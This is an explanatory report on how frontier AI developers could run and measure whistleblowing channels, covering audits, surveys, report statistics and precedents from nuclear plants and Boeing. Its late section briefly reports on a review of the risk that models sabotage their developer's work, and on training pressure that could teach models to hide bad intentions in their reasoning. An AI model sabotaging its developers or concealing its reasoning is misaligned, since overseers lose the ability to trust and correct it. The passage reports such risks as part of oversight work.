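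An outside ombudsperson is a neutral person who hears concerns in confidence and helps resolve them. Staff may tell an outsider things they wouldn't tell Compliance, but the ombudsperson generally can't order anyone to rerun a test. SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't mention outside ombudspersons, so a company that appoints one should make the role part of its official process. AIWI offers a more limited service, Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously question independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell the engineer whether six weeks of training is likely to matter, but couldn't inspect the logs.

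### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that internal auditors could also act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Schuett argues that they could also find ineffective safety practices and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks.

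This arrangement would suit the engineer's complaint. Auditors could compare the version tested with the version released for every model that year, and find out whether her case was a single mistake or part of a pattern. If they already request test logs routinely, the testing team wouldn't learn from one more request that somebody had complained.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise poor practice. The last problem is the hardest to fix at an AI developer, because the people best able to judge a biological weapons evaluation probably work on the evaluation team. A company could lend the auditors specialists from other teams or hire outside experts. It would also have to decide what happens when auditors and managers disagree, since auditors normally report a problem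 and leave managers to correct it.

### What nuclear plants tried

American nuclear plants have had a similar arrangement for decades. Most run an employee concerns programme, where workers can take a safety concern if they don't want to raise it with their managers or have already tried. The programme's staff can investigate or ask engineers from another department to do so, and they can keep the worker's name confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages these programmes but doesn't require them. Workers can also go straight to the NRC, and its rules prohibit retaliation against those who do.

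The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows what can happen when a company handles such concerns badly. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, complained that the plant was moving too much hot fuel into its storage pool too soon after shutting down a reactor, contrary to the assumptions behind its licence. As with the skipped test, the company wasn't keeping a written safety commitment. Galatis pressed the matter internally for years before going to the NRC.

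In October 1996, while all three Millstone reactors were shut down, the NRC ordered their owner to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent team to oversee it. The company kept its internal programme, but outsiders judged whether it worked, and the NRC could keep the reactors closed until the agency was satisfied. The first reactor restarted in 1998.

AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's employee concerns programmes, but they couldn't supply a regulator like the NRC, which has inspectors based at each operating plant who can read the records and talk to the staff. California's attorney general has nobody in a similar position at OpenAI. Nuclear operators also work under detailed licence conditions, whereas AI developers largely write their own commitments. Even with these advantages, the nuclear programmes sometimes fail. In March 2016 the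 NRC warned the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant didn't feel free to raise safety concerns, even though the authority had such a programme.

### What evidence would settle the choice

On present evidence, the engineer's question about the tested version should go to internal auditors who report to the board, and her question about the danger should go to Compliance, working with experts who had no part in the release. This recommendation is based mainly on avoiding conflicts of interest, and results from real cases could prove it wrong.

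A company could get such results by having outside experts re-examine a sample of closed cases. If the experts mostly reversed Compliance's decisions on technical grounds, the company should give more responsibility to the executive who understands the framework. If they mostly reversed that executive's decisions in cases where he had approved the release, it should send reports to audit or the board instead. If auditors kept confirming breaches that managers then ignored, the auditors would need the power to suspend a release, or a committee that would do it for them.

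Anthropic already tests its hotline, and it could extend those tests by submitting a report of a fictional breach with a known answer and following it to a finding. Repeating this with several recipients would show which of them reached the right answer, how long each took, and whether the person accused found out about the report.

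## Whether staff know and trust the channel

Before any of these recipients can look into the outdated test, the engineer has to know the channel exists and believe she can use it safely. A company can check this by asking staff in a familiarity survey whether they know the channel, understand it and would use it.

### Six questions, in order

A staff survey is more useful if it asks about six things in order than if it asks "Are you familiar with our reporting channel?", because a "no" to that question could mean several things that need different remedies. The order matters because someone who has never heard of the hotline can't have a useful opinion about whether it is anonymous. The company can tell what to fix first from where most people start answering "no".

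| What to measure | Sample question | What to do if many people fail |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the channel | "Your manager won't discuss a skipped safety test. Where else in the company could you report it?" (open answer) | Tell people about it when they join and every year afterwards |
| Can find it | "Find the reporting form and copy the code word at the top of the page." | Add links and search terms |
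| Knows what it covers | "The company tested an older version of a model than the one it released, but broke no law. Does the channel accept this?" (yes, no, not sure) | Put examples in the policy |
| Believes it is anonymous | "If you left your name off a report, how likely is it that a manager would learn who wrote it?" | Find out what people fear, and whether they are right |
| Expects action | "How likely is it that someone who could order a new test would read your evidence?" | Tell staff how earlier cases ended, without names |
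| Would use it | "Your own manager approved that release. What would you do first?" (options include the hotline, a regulator, a journalist and nothing) | Ask why, and separate fear from a preference for talking to colleagues |

The first three questions have right answers, so they are more reliable than asking people to rate their own knowledge. An employee who clicked through a training course two years ago may honestly say she knows the channel without knowing whether it accepts a complaint about an outdated test. OpenAI's channel does, while at Anthropic the answer depends on whether the Responsible Scaling Policy required the test, which many people would probably get wrong. The Anthropic employee who described the company's channel in public would surely have rated himself as familiar with it, but a test would have shown that he had to search for the link.

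Staff can also answer correctly by guessing. If only 20% of staff know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the other 80% guess at random, about 60% will answer correctly. Offering "not sure" as an answer reduces the guessing.

The questions on anonymity and action measure what staff believe, and staff who distrust the channel may be right. If only three people opened the test logs, the engineer has good reason to doubt that she would stay anonymous, and the company would be giving her bad advice if it tried to persuade her otherwise.

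Answers to the last question are only predictions. Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowing cases and found that fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of them. Those people reported anyway, so staff who express little trust may still speak up. Others will say in a survey that they would report a problem, then keep quiet when they see one. The company should therefore also ask what staff have done, for example whether they had a safety concern in the past year that they didn't raise, and why.

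*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers in which 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares. The 82% figure is weak evidence about hotlines because it concerns meetings and includes worries about inaccurate products as well as dangerous models. The reasons are more useful because a trusted anonymous channel could ease both fears.

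Workers elsewhere have similar fears. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), one-third of more than 1,000 Americans said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. Outten & Golden, the law firm that commissioned the survey, has a whistleblower practice. The one-third figure isn't directly comparable with the 82%, because it concerns a hypothetical report and the 82% concerns past silence.

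### What is known about AI developers

No AI developer appears to have published a figure for how many of its staff know or trust its channel. The most widely cited comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), did not request one. Its 16 questions to companies about whistleblowing covered matters such as deadlines and who receives reports, but not whether staff had heard of the channel. The institute did later give every company a zero for effectiveness metrics.

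Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy doesn't commit it to surveying staff about the channel, so Anthropic could pass that review even if half its employees had never heard of the channel. Developers that give employees written notice of their rights under SB 53 will know how many covered employees acknowledged the notice, but an acknowledgement shows only that someone received it.

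The best available evidence comes from AIWI, which interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. AIWI reports that "a large share" of them did not know of or understand their company's internal system, but does not say how many people it interviewed or how large the share was. It also found that staff suspected a report would be ineffective, or even a trap. One insider thought that using an official channel was more likely to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" than outright dismissal. The survey should therefore cover both, because someone who trusts the company not to fire her may still expect worse projects and a smaller bonus.

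These interviews can establish that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people who talk to a whistleblower group are probably warier of their employers than their colleagues are. AIWI did come away from its conversations with a reasonably good impression of at least one company's system, but it didn't name the company.

AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The survey has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

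An anonymous survey open to anyone with the link could attract impostors. AIWI tries to screen them out by controlling recruitment, asking trivial questions only an insider could answer, and removing contradictory responses. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean that it records how long people take but keeps nothing that identifies them. If so, it should say this, because security engineers at these companies are likely to notice the contradiction.

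AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt their employer by answering. This removes one reason to exaggerate, but it means a job applicant can't learn from the results whether Meta's staff trust Meta's channel. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one yet.

### The European code's indicators

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes what such a survey might find at a well-run company. The chapter is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

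In Measure 8.3 of the chapter, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One of its seven example indicators is an anonymous survey showing that staff know where to report systemic risks, feel comfortable doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Other examples include that staff actively use the internal channels, that reports lead to appropriate action, and that workers are told about the whistleblower protection policy every year.

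Signatories don't have to run the survey. The indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a developer could point to its annual notice instead. The chapter sets no minimum response rate or pass mark, and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A developer could survey a tenth of its staff, get mostly positive answers and cite them as evidence of a healthy culture.

The survey indicator also leaves out three of the six questions: whether staff can find the channel, believe it is anonymous and expect anyone to act. It covers awareness, a kind of understanding and something close to willingness to report, but someone who is comfortable raising concerns with her team might still distrust the hotline. Even so, the indicator is the closest thing AI developers have to an official standard for familiarity surveys, and they could add the missing questions with very little effort.

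### One hundred answers from a thousand staff

Suppose a developer emails a survey to its 1,000 staff. One hundred answer, and 80 of them say they know the channel. The developer announces that 80% of its staff know how to report a concern.

If the 100 are typical of everyone else, the sampling margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percentage points. It falls to about 7 points after a correction for the fact that the 100 make up a tenth of the whole staff. On that assumption, the true share is probably between 73% and 87%.

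But the margin of error doesn't account for the fact that the 100 respondents chose to answer. Eighty of them know the channel, and the survey has no answers from the other 900 staff. If none of those 900 know it, the true share is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. If they all do, it is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. People who have never heard of the channel may well ignore an email about it, in which case 80% is too high.

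The gap between the two extremes always equals the share of staff who didn't answer, here 90 points. If 700 people had answered and 560 of them knew the channel, the result would still be 80%, but the extremes would be 56% and 86%.

Emailing everyone again may only bring in more people like those who already answered. It takes less work to pick 100 of the 900 at random and try hard to reach them, by giving them working time to answer and sending several reminders. Say that 90 answer and 45 know the channel. Depending on the ten who still haven't answered, between 45% and 55% of the 100 know it. Applied to all 900, that is 405 to 495 people, and adding the original 80 puts the true share between about 49% and 58%. Following up only 100 people adds a sampling margin of about 8 points on each side, which widens the range to roughly 40% to 66%. That range is wide, but it's enough to show that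 the announced 80% was wrong.

The company can also compare the people who answered with its staff list. If half the staff are engineers but only a fifth of the answers came from engineers, it can give the engineers' answers more weight. Weighting doesn't help if the engineers who answered trust the company more than those who didn't, which is quite possible in a survey about trust.

### Why staff may distrust the survey

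An employee has good reasons to be careful when answering her employer's questions. If she says she would report a skipped test to a regulator or a journalist, she has identified herself as a possible whistleblower before anything has happened. Even without her name, her team, office and length of service could be enough to single her out.

At least one former insider told AIWI that managers at their company automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. An employee who knows this will probably assume the company tracks its surveys too. She can skip the survey or give a safe answer, and either choice makes the results look better than they should.

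News from colleagues also affects trust. According to Koch and his co-authors, Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account, but whoever is right, its staff may now answer the question about anonymity differently, which would make a survey from September out of date.

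A company can make its survey safer by having a university or another outside body run it. The outside body can keep the list of who has answered separate from the answers, which lets it send reminders without knowing who said what. It should not publish results for groups of fewer than ten people, and it should give the findings to staff and the board at the same time so that managers can't edit them first. Free-text answers are useful, but colleagues may recognise someone's writing.

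If an employer and an outside group asked staff the same questions, the employer's results would probably be too favourable and the outside group's too negative, because outside surveys tend to attract people who are already worried. Companies may also not cooperate with outside surveys. The cease-and-desist letter that AIWI received followed a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer. A question on which both surveys found low trust would be a good place to start improving the channel.

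### What outsiders found at Boeing and nuclear plants

Boeing had an anonymous reporting programme called Speak Up. In February 2024, following two fatal crashes of the 737 Max, an expert panel appointed by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on the company's safety culture. The panel's 24 members spent a year on the review (Rosenblatt, *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*). They interviewed more than 250 employees at six locations and read 4,000 pages of documents (Flying, *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*).

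In its interviews, the panel found problems at most of the six steps. AIN's *Boeing Missing Key Elements of Safety Culture* (2024) reports that the panel couldn't find a "consistent and clear" safety reporting channel in the business unit, and that employees didn't know which of several systems to use or when. Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024) reports that employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up and preferred to go to their managers. They also doubted that their suggestions would change anything. Many worried that reporting a problem that might delay an aircraft could affect their pay or their place in the order for furloughs. Asking employees only whether they had heard of Speak Up would have missed nearly all of these problems.

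Employees' preference for raising concerns with managers is hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic would consider it healthy, but at Boeing it came with distrust of the anonymous route, and the panel questioned whether the programme was effective. This is why, in the table's sample question, the employee's own manager approved the release, so that her answer shows whether she has anywhere else to take a concern.

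The panel's report, which the FAA published, also found that Boeing's safety procedures and training were "in a constant state of change", which confused employees. AI developers' rules can change quickly too. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and has a separate framework for SB 53. Even if most of the revisions didn't change the reporting channel, an employee who learned the rules in January could easily be wrong by August about what counts as a breach. Developers should therefore run a familiarity survey after each major revision.

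Interviews are better than multiple-choice surveys for finding out why people distrust a channel, because a survey may miss a reason that nobody thought to list. But interviews with 250 people can't show what percentage of Boeing's workforce distrusted Speak Up. Safety-culture assessments at American nuclear plants commonly combine staff surveys with interviews and observation of people at work.

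In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid. When the NRC let the plant restart in March 2004, it ordered the owner to commission outside assessments every year for five years. These had to cover the plant's safety culture, including whether workers felt free to raise concerns. Requiring yearly outside checks was sensible, because good results on a single survey just before the restart would have been easy to produce and might not have lasted. No AI developer is under a comparable order to have outsiders assess its safety culture.

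Surveys can also hide fear within a small group. The NRC's warning about Watts Bar concerned the operators, who are a small part of a plant's staff. If 40 operators at a site of 1,000 workers are afraid to speak and everyone else is content, a site-wide survey will show 96% approval. At an AI developer, the people who test for biological weapons risks may be an even smaller group, and they are among the people most likely to see a skipped test. The company can't publish a separate result for a team of eight without exposing its members, but an outside interviewer could talk to all eight and report only the themes to the board.

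### Checks that need no survey

A company can test the first three steps directly. It could ask 20 randomly chosen employees to find the form for reporting a breach of the safety framework, time them, and count anyone who gives up as a failure. If 12 find the form in about two minutes and eight never find it, the company should report that 40% failed, since the two-minute average leaves out those eight. Twenty people are too few for a precise rate, but eight failures are enough to justify fixing the link. Some of the 20 should try from a personal phone outside the office network, because a careful reporter would do the same.

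OpenAI lists telling a manager as one way to report misconduct, so managers need checking too. Compliance staff could ask a sample of managers what they would do if an engineer told them about the outdated test. A manager who would speak informally to the testing team might alert the people under suspicion and leave no record of the complaint.

Anthropic already uses test reports to check its hotline. They can show that the form works, that an acknowledgement arrives on time and that an anonymous reporter can log back in. They can also provide some evidence about anonymity if a company challenges its own security engineers to identify who filed one, using network logs, timestamps and anything else they can get. If the engineers fail, staff have a better reason to trust the channel than a promise in a policy, and if they succeed, the company has found the flaw before it exposed anyone. The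 test report should include the kind of detail a real one would, such as a meeting date or the name of a log file, because what a reporter writes may identify her even if the technology doesn't.

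## What the number of reports shows

A developer can run all these checks, find that the form works and the anonymity holds, and still go a year without a report about AI safety. Perhaps nothing went seriously wrong, but staff may also have settled their worries in ordinary discussion, never heard of the channel, or been too afraid to use it. A large number of reports is no easier to interpret, because the company could have many problems or its staff could trust it enough to report small ones.

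People can raise serious disagreements in ordinary discussion, which the number of reports doesn't include. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Senior people had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A company where people argue like this may receive few formal reports because they already raise their concerns in discussion.

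Some executives make zero reports their goal, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it. The article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

### Stubben and Welch's study

The best evidence that more reports can be a good sign comes from Stubben and Welch (2020), *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 public US companies, using NAVEX data from 2004 to 2017. An article by Welch in Security Magazine puts the number of companies at roughly 5,000, which may include companies they had data on but could not analyse.

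The researchers judged how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often management reviewed them. They did not see any names or the text of the reports. They compared this activity with each company's later lawsuits and settlements.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier draft, gives the size of the differences for a one-standard-deviation increase in use. If use follows a bell curve, that is roughly the step from an average company to one with higher use than 84% of the others.

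| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

A company that would otherwise pay $10 million in settlements over three years would pay about $8 million. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives different one-year figures, 3.8% and 9.1%, but the difference is too small to matter.

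Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, those companies should have had more. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues.

Good management could also explain both findings. The companies that used their systems most were older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance tended to use them less. Competent managers may promote the hotline and avoid being sued for other reasons. In that case, a company that doubled its reports with a poster campaign might see no change in its lawsuits. The measure of activity also includes how often managers review reports, so it partly measures their diligence. However, the 2020 article links the volume of reports alone to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

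Stubben and Welch's summary says only that they found no evidence that more internal reporting went with more complaints to outside regulators. Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018) says that it went with fewer. Its author disclosed that NAVEX had paid him to write its own paper about the research. Even the weaker claim should reassure a company that fears encouraging internal reports will send more people to the authorities.

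Australia's corporate regulator, which does not sell hotlines, found a similar pattern. Companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally received more disclosures per 100 employees (ASIC, 2025). However, *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, warns that these systems may give a false impression of compliance at a company where misconduct is common. The study tested them with mild and hesitant punishment for misconduct, which it considers usual in practice.

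All this evidence concerns ordinary corporate wrongdoing, such as harassment, theft and false accounts. If an AI developer skips a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, that may never harm anyone or lead to a lawsuit. The study therefore can't show that an AI developer with many reports builds safer models, but it gives directors a good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news.

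### What other companies receive

The usual benchmark comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and related software to companies, including Anthropic, so it benefits when companies believe many reports are a good sign. According to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), the median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record and nearly 5% more than in each of the previous two years.

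The figure covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 NAVEX customers, but it excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*). A company with 1,000 staff is therefore counted only if it received at least one report per 100 employees. This makes the benchmark too high for companies of that size, because it leaves out those with very few reports.

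The average is also nearly twice the median. According to NAVEX (2026), the organisations in its data have 77 million employees, so their 2.37 million reports come to about 3.1 per 100 employees. This means that some large organisations receive far more reports per head than the typical one. In 2024, organisations based in North America received more than twice as many reports per head as those based in Europe, which received 0.67 per 100 employees (NAVEX, 2025).

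Economic conditions can change the number of reports even if the channel stays the same. *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary of the benchmark for corporate lawyers, notes that reporting often fell in earlier periods of economic uncertainty because people were afraid to draw attention to themselves.

Safecall (2026), a British hotline provider, reports that 56% of its cases came from people who didn't give their names. A high anonymity rate may mean that staff are afraid, but it may also mean they believe the anonymous option works.

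NAVEX says its customers' substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that investigators confirmed, fell slightly in 2025. Cases also took longer to close. The median for "workplace civility" cases, which involve rude or abusive behaviour short of harassment, rose from 19 days to 31. Complaints about an AI model will probably take longer, because investigating them may require a new test.

Most reports are about workplace conduct, not product safety. The share was 54% in NAVEX's data for 2024, according to Mondaq's *Signals Show Heightened Stress On Workplace Cultures*. The JD Supra version of the article adds that retaliation made up 3.08% of reports, and that investigators confirmed only 18% of those. Many of the unconfirmed complaints may have been unfounded, but it is also hard to prove that a manager gave someone a bad review in retaliation.

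Companies also differ in what they count as a report. In Mitratech's *Global Focus on Hotline Program Management Intensifies as Workplace Risks Shift* (2026), another vendor's analysis, 41% of workplace-conduct reports were general inquiries from staff about the rules. Workplace conduct made up more than half of all reports, so these inquiries were at least a fifth of the total. Anthropic doesn't count informal questions about its safety framework as reports, so its figures would be lower than those of a company that does, even if staff at both behaved the same way.

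### A year without a safety report

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and receives 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year, slightly below NAVEX's median. It expects 75 reports. If 2% of them concern AI safety, it expects

5,000 × 0.015 × 0.02 = 1.5

safety reports a year. The 2% is an assumption, since no AI developer has published the real share.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly k reports is λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718. For no reports at all, this simplifies to

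e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

The developer therefore has a 22% chance of receiving no safety reports in a year, even if the channel works perfectly. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumptions | Safety reports expected each year | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 2% about safety | 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
| 5,000 staff, 1% about safety | 0.75 | 47% | 11% |
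| 5,000 staff, 5% about safety | 3.75 | 2% | almost nil |
| 5,000 staff, 2% about safety, European reporting rate | 0.67 | 51% | 13% |
| 1,000 staff, 2% about safety | 0.3 | 74% | 41% |

A year without safety reports is still some evidence of a problem. Suppose fear stops three-quarters of the safety reports that staff would otherwise make. The developer in the first row would then expect 0.375 reports a year and would have a 69% chance of receiving none, compared with 22% if the channel worked. A year without reports is therefore about three times as likely if fear is suppressing them. A director who had thought fear and a working channel equally likely should now put the chance of fear at about 75%. After three years without reports, the ratio is about 29 and the director should be about 97% sure that fear is the explanation.

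However, OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their policies in 2026, so three years of figures would combine results from different versions of each company's channel.

Real reports also tend to cluster. If one bad launch leads three people to complain, their reports aren't independent. If the developer still averaged 1.5 reports a year, but they always came in threes about the same event, it would have one such event every two years on average. The chance of a year with no reports would then rise to e^(−0.5), or 61%.

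Developers could get an answer sooner by pooling their figures. Six companies like the one in the example would expect nine safety reports a year in total, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 8,000. But if nobody dared to use the channel at one of the six, the expected total would fall only to 7.5. The total ordinarily varies by about 3 in either direction from year to year, so the drop would go unnoticed. A pooled total can show whether staff across the industry report concerns at all, but identifying a single failing company requires that company's own figures.

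The total number of reports is more useful for spotting a sudden change. If 75 reports are expected, the count would usually vary by chance between about 58 and 92, so a fall to 40 would need an explanation. But if more than half of those 75 reports concern workplace conduct, a normal total shows mainly that staff will complain about how colleagues treat them. The engineer could work at a company with a hotline that gets many reports and still have good reason to fear reporting a skipped test.

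### What AI developers have released

The closest thing to a published usage figure for an AI developer's channel is a statement from Anthropic that it had received no reports of a particular kind. METR reviewed the company's report on the risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would sabotage its work or otherwise act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about that report or the documents behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's answer that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy "related to sabotage risks or mitigations".

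AIWI was probably referring to this answer when it wrote that Anthropic had informally given METR information about use of the channel. The answer is much narrower than a count of all reports, since a complaint about a biological weapons test or a missed deadline wouldn't be included. METR also doesn't state what period it covers or how many people could have reported. If a fifth of the safety reports in the example concerned sabotage, the developer would expect 0.3 such reports a year and have a 74% chance of receiving none. One would therefore expect Anthropic's zero whether its channel was good or bad.

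METR's review also shows why outsiders should ask how a company arrived at such an answer. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the models to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, to make its claims of finding nothing concerning more convincing. The same advice applies to whistleblowing reports.

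Anthropic published its first regular Risk Report in February 2026 and another on 14 August. The Next Web's account of the August report gives no total for staff reports, but it describes a tip that someone outside the company sent in April. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An annual total would count a tip this valuable the same as a trivial complaint.

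The August report also shows how a count of zero can mislead. For eleven months, a setting on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers switched off both the filters against biological weapons content and the logging of flagged messages. The log would have shown no flagged messages from about 50,000 users, whether or not any of them had misused the models. Anthropic later searched the conversations themselves and found no clearly concerning misuse.

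Even less data is available for the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's evidence up to June 2026 included no usage figures from any of the nine developers it assessed. Large developers should already have much of this data, because they need it for SB 53's quarterly reports to officers and directors.

SB 53 also requires the state attorney general to produce an annual report from 1 January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. This will show whether insiders report to the state, but not how often they use their company's channel. Because the information is aggregated, it may not reveal which developers the reports concerned.

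### A minimum set of figures

The following seven figures would show outsiders whether people use a channel and what happens when they do. A company should publish them with the results of a survey on how familiar staff are with the channel, because the same number of reports means something different if half the staff have never heard of it.

| Figure | Definition | How a company could game it | Risk to a reporter when numbers are small |
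|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | New reports in the year per 100 people allowed to use the channel, with questions counted separately | Treat complaints as informal questions, or count questions to look busy | Low for the whole company, high for a small team |
| AI safety reports | Reports alleging that a model is dangerous or that the company broke its safety framework, classified by what the reporter alleged | Relabel them as technical disagreements | High, because colleagues may connect a single report with a known dispute |
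| Anonymity rate | Share of reports made without a name | Press people to identify themselves | High if broken down by topic or team |
| Substantiation rate | Share of closed reports whose allegation the investigation confirmed, wholly or partly | Drop inconclusive cases from the total, or confirm only a trivial part | High if only one case closed |
| Closing time | Median days from receipt to a final answer, plus the number of cases open for more than 90 days | Close cases early and open new ones for the same complaint | Moderate, because the timing may match a known inquiry |
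| Retaliation | Share of reporters who say they suffered it within 12 months, and the share of those complaints that investigators confirmed | Ask too early, or leave out people who have left | Very high, because colleagues know who lost a job or a promotion |
| Corrective action | Number of reports that led the company to rerun a test, delay a release, change a rule or discipline someone | Count trivial changes | High if the description names the test or release |

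Dividing reports by the number of eligible people can make a channel look far busier than it is when few people are eligible. If a developer opens its process only to 50 covered employees and one of them reports, it can announce two reports per 100 eligible people, which is above NAVEX's median. The company should therefore also publish the number of eligible people. Opening the channel to all staff would avoid this distortion and make reporters harder to identify.

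The substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that investigators confirm, needs the same care. Suppose a company receives 75 reports and closes 65 of them. Investigators confirm 25, reject 25 and can't reach a conclusion on 15. The substantiation rate is 25 ÷ 65, or 38%, but the company could report 50% by leaving out the inconclusive cases. Neither figure is obviously good or bad, because a company that gets staff to report concerns before they are sure should expect to confirm a smaller share of their reports.

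OpenAI would have particular trouble reporting this figure because its review of an AI Safety Concern doesn't have to decide whether anyone broke a rule. The company could instead publish how many reviews ended with no change, how many went to senior leadership or the board, and how many changed a decision.

Median closing times can leave out the hardest cases because they cover only closed ones. If a company closes eight cases in 20 days each and leaves two open for 200, its median closing time is 20 days. The table therefore also has an entry for the number of cases still open after 90 days. A complaint that threatens a launch is more likely to stay open that long than one about an expense claim.

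Small numbers create a more serious problem, because publishing them can confirm a manager's suspicion about who made a report. If the engineer's manager remembers her question in the team chat and then sees a published count of one AI safety report for that year, the manager would probably conclude that she made it.

The standard precaution is to replace any number below five with "fewer than five". This fails if the company publishes all the other numbers exactly. If there are 75 reports in total, and 41 concern workplace conduct, 20 business integrity and 12 security, anyone can work out that the other two concern safety. To prevent this, the company has to hide or round at least one more number.

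It could also publish safety reports as a three-year total. The developer in the example would expect 4.5 reports in that time, so it would still have a 53% chance of receiving fewer than five. If it updated the total every year, readers could sometimes work out the newest year's count by comparing two editions. Publishing totals for three-year periods that don't overlap prevents this, but the public may then wait three years to learn that a channel is failing.

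Six such developers could publish a pooled total every year with only about a 5% chance of it falling below five. Pooling protects reporters well because it hides each company's figures, but this also hides a channel that has failed. An outside auditor could address this by checking each company's exact figures and a sample of its files, then stating publicly whether any channel gives cause for concern. To check the retaliation figure, the auditor should contact reporters directly, including those who have left the company, because people who have left have less to fear from it and may be the ones it least wants to count.

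## Reporting when the information is secret

An outside auditor has the developer's permission to read its files, but an employee who shows them to an outsider may be breaking a confidentiality agreement and may also be giving away some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

### What each side fears

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it and can train away its safeguards. Methods are even easier to take, because one sentence about how a company built a model could save a rival months of failed experiments. OpenAI also cites national security as a reason for forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets.

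Developers keep some secrets even from outsiders they trust. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories. One excluded category was model architectures, the internal designs of its models, which Anthropic thought were too likely to leak.

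Secrecy makes some concerns harder to report than others. To show that her company tested the wrong model, the engineer needs only two version names, two dates and a page of the safety framework, none of which would help a competitor much. She would need test results and details of the training to show that six more weeks of training made the model more dangerous. She might also need the test's questions about biological weapons, and those questions could be dangerous if the wrong people saw them.

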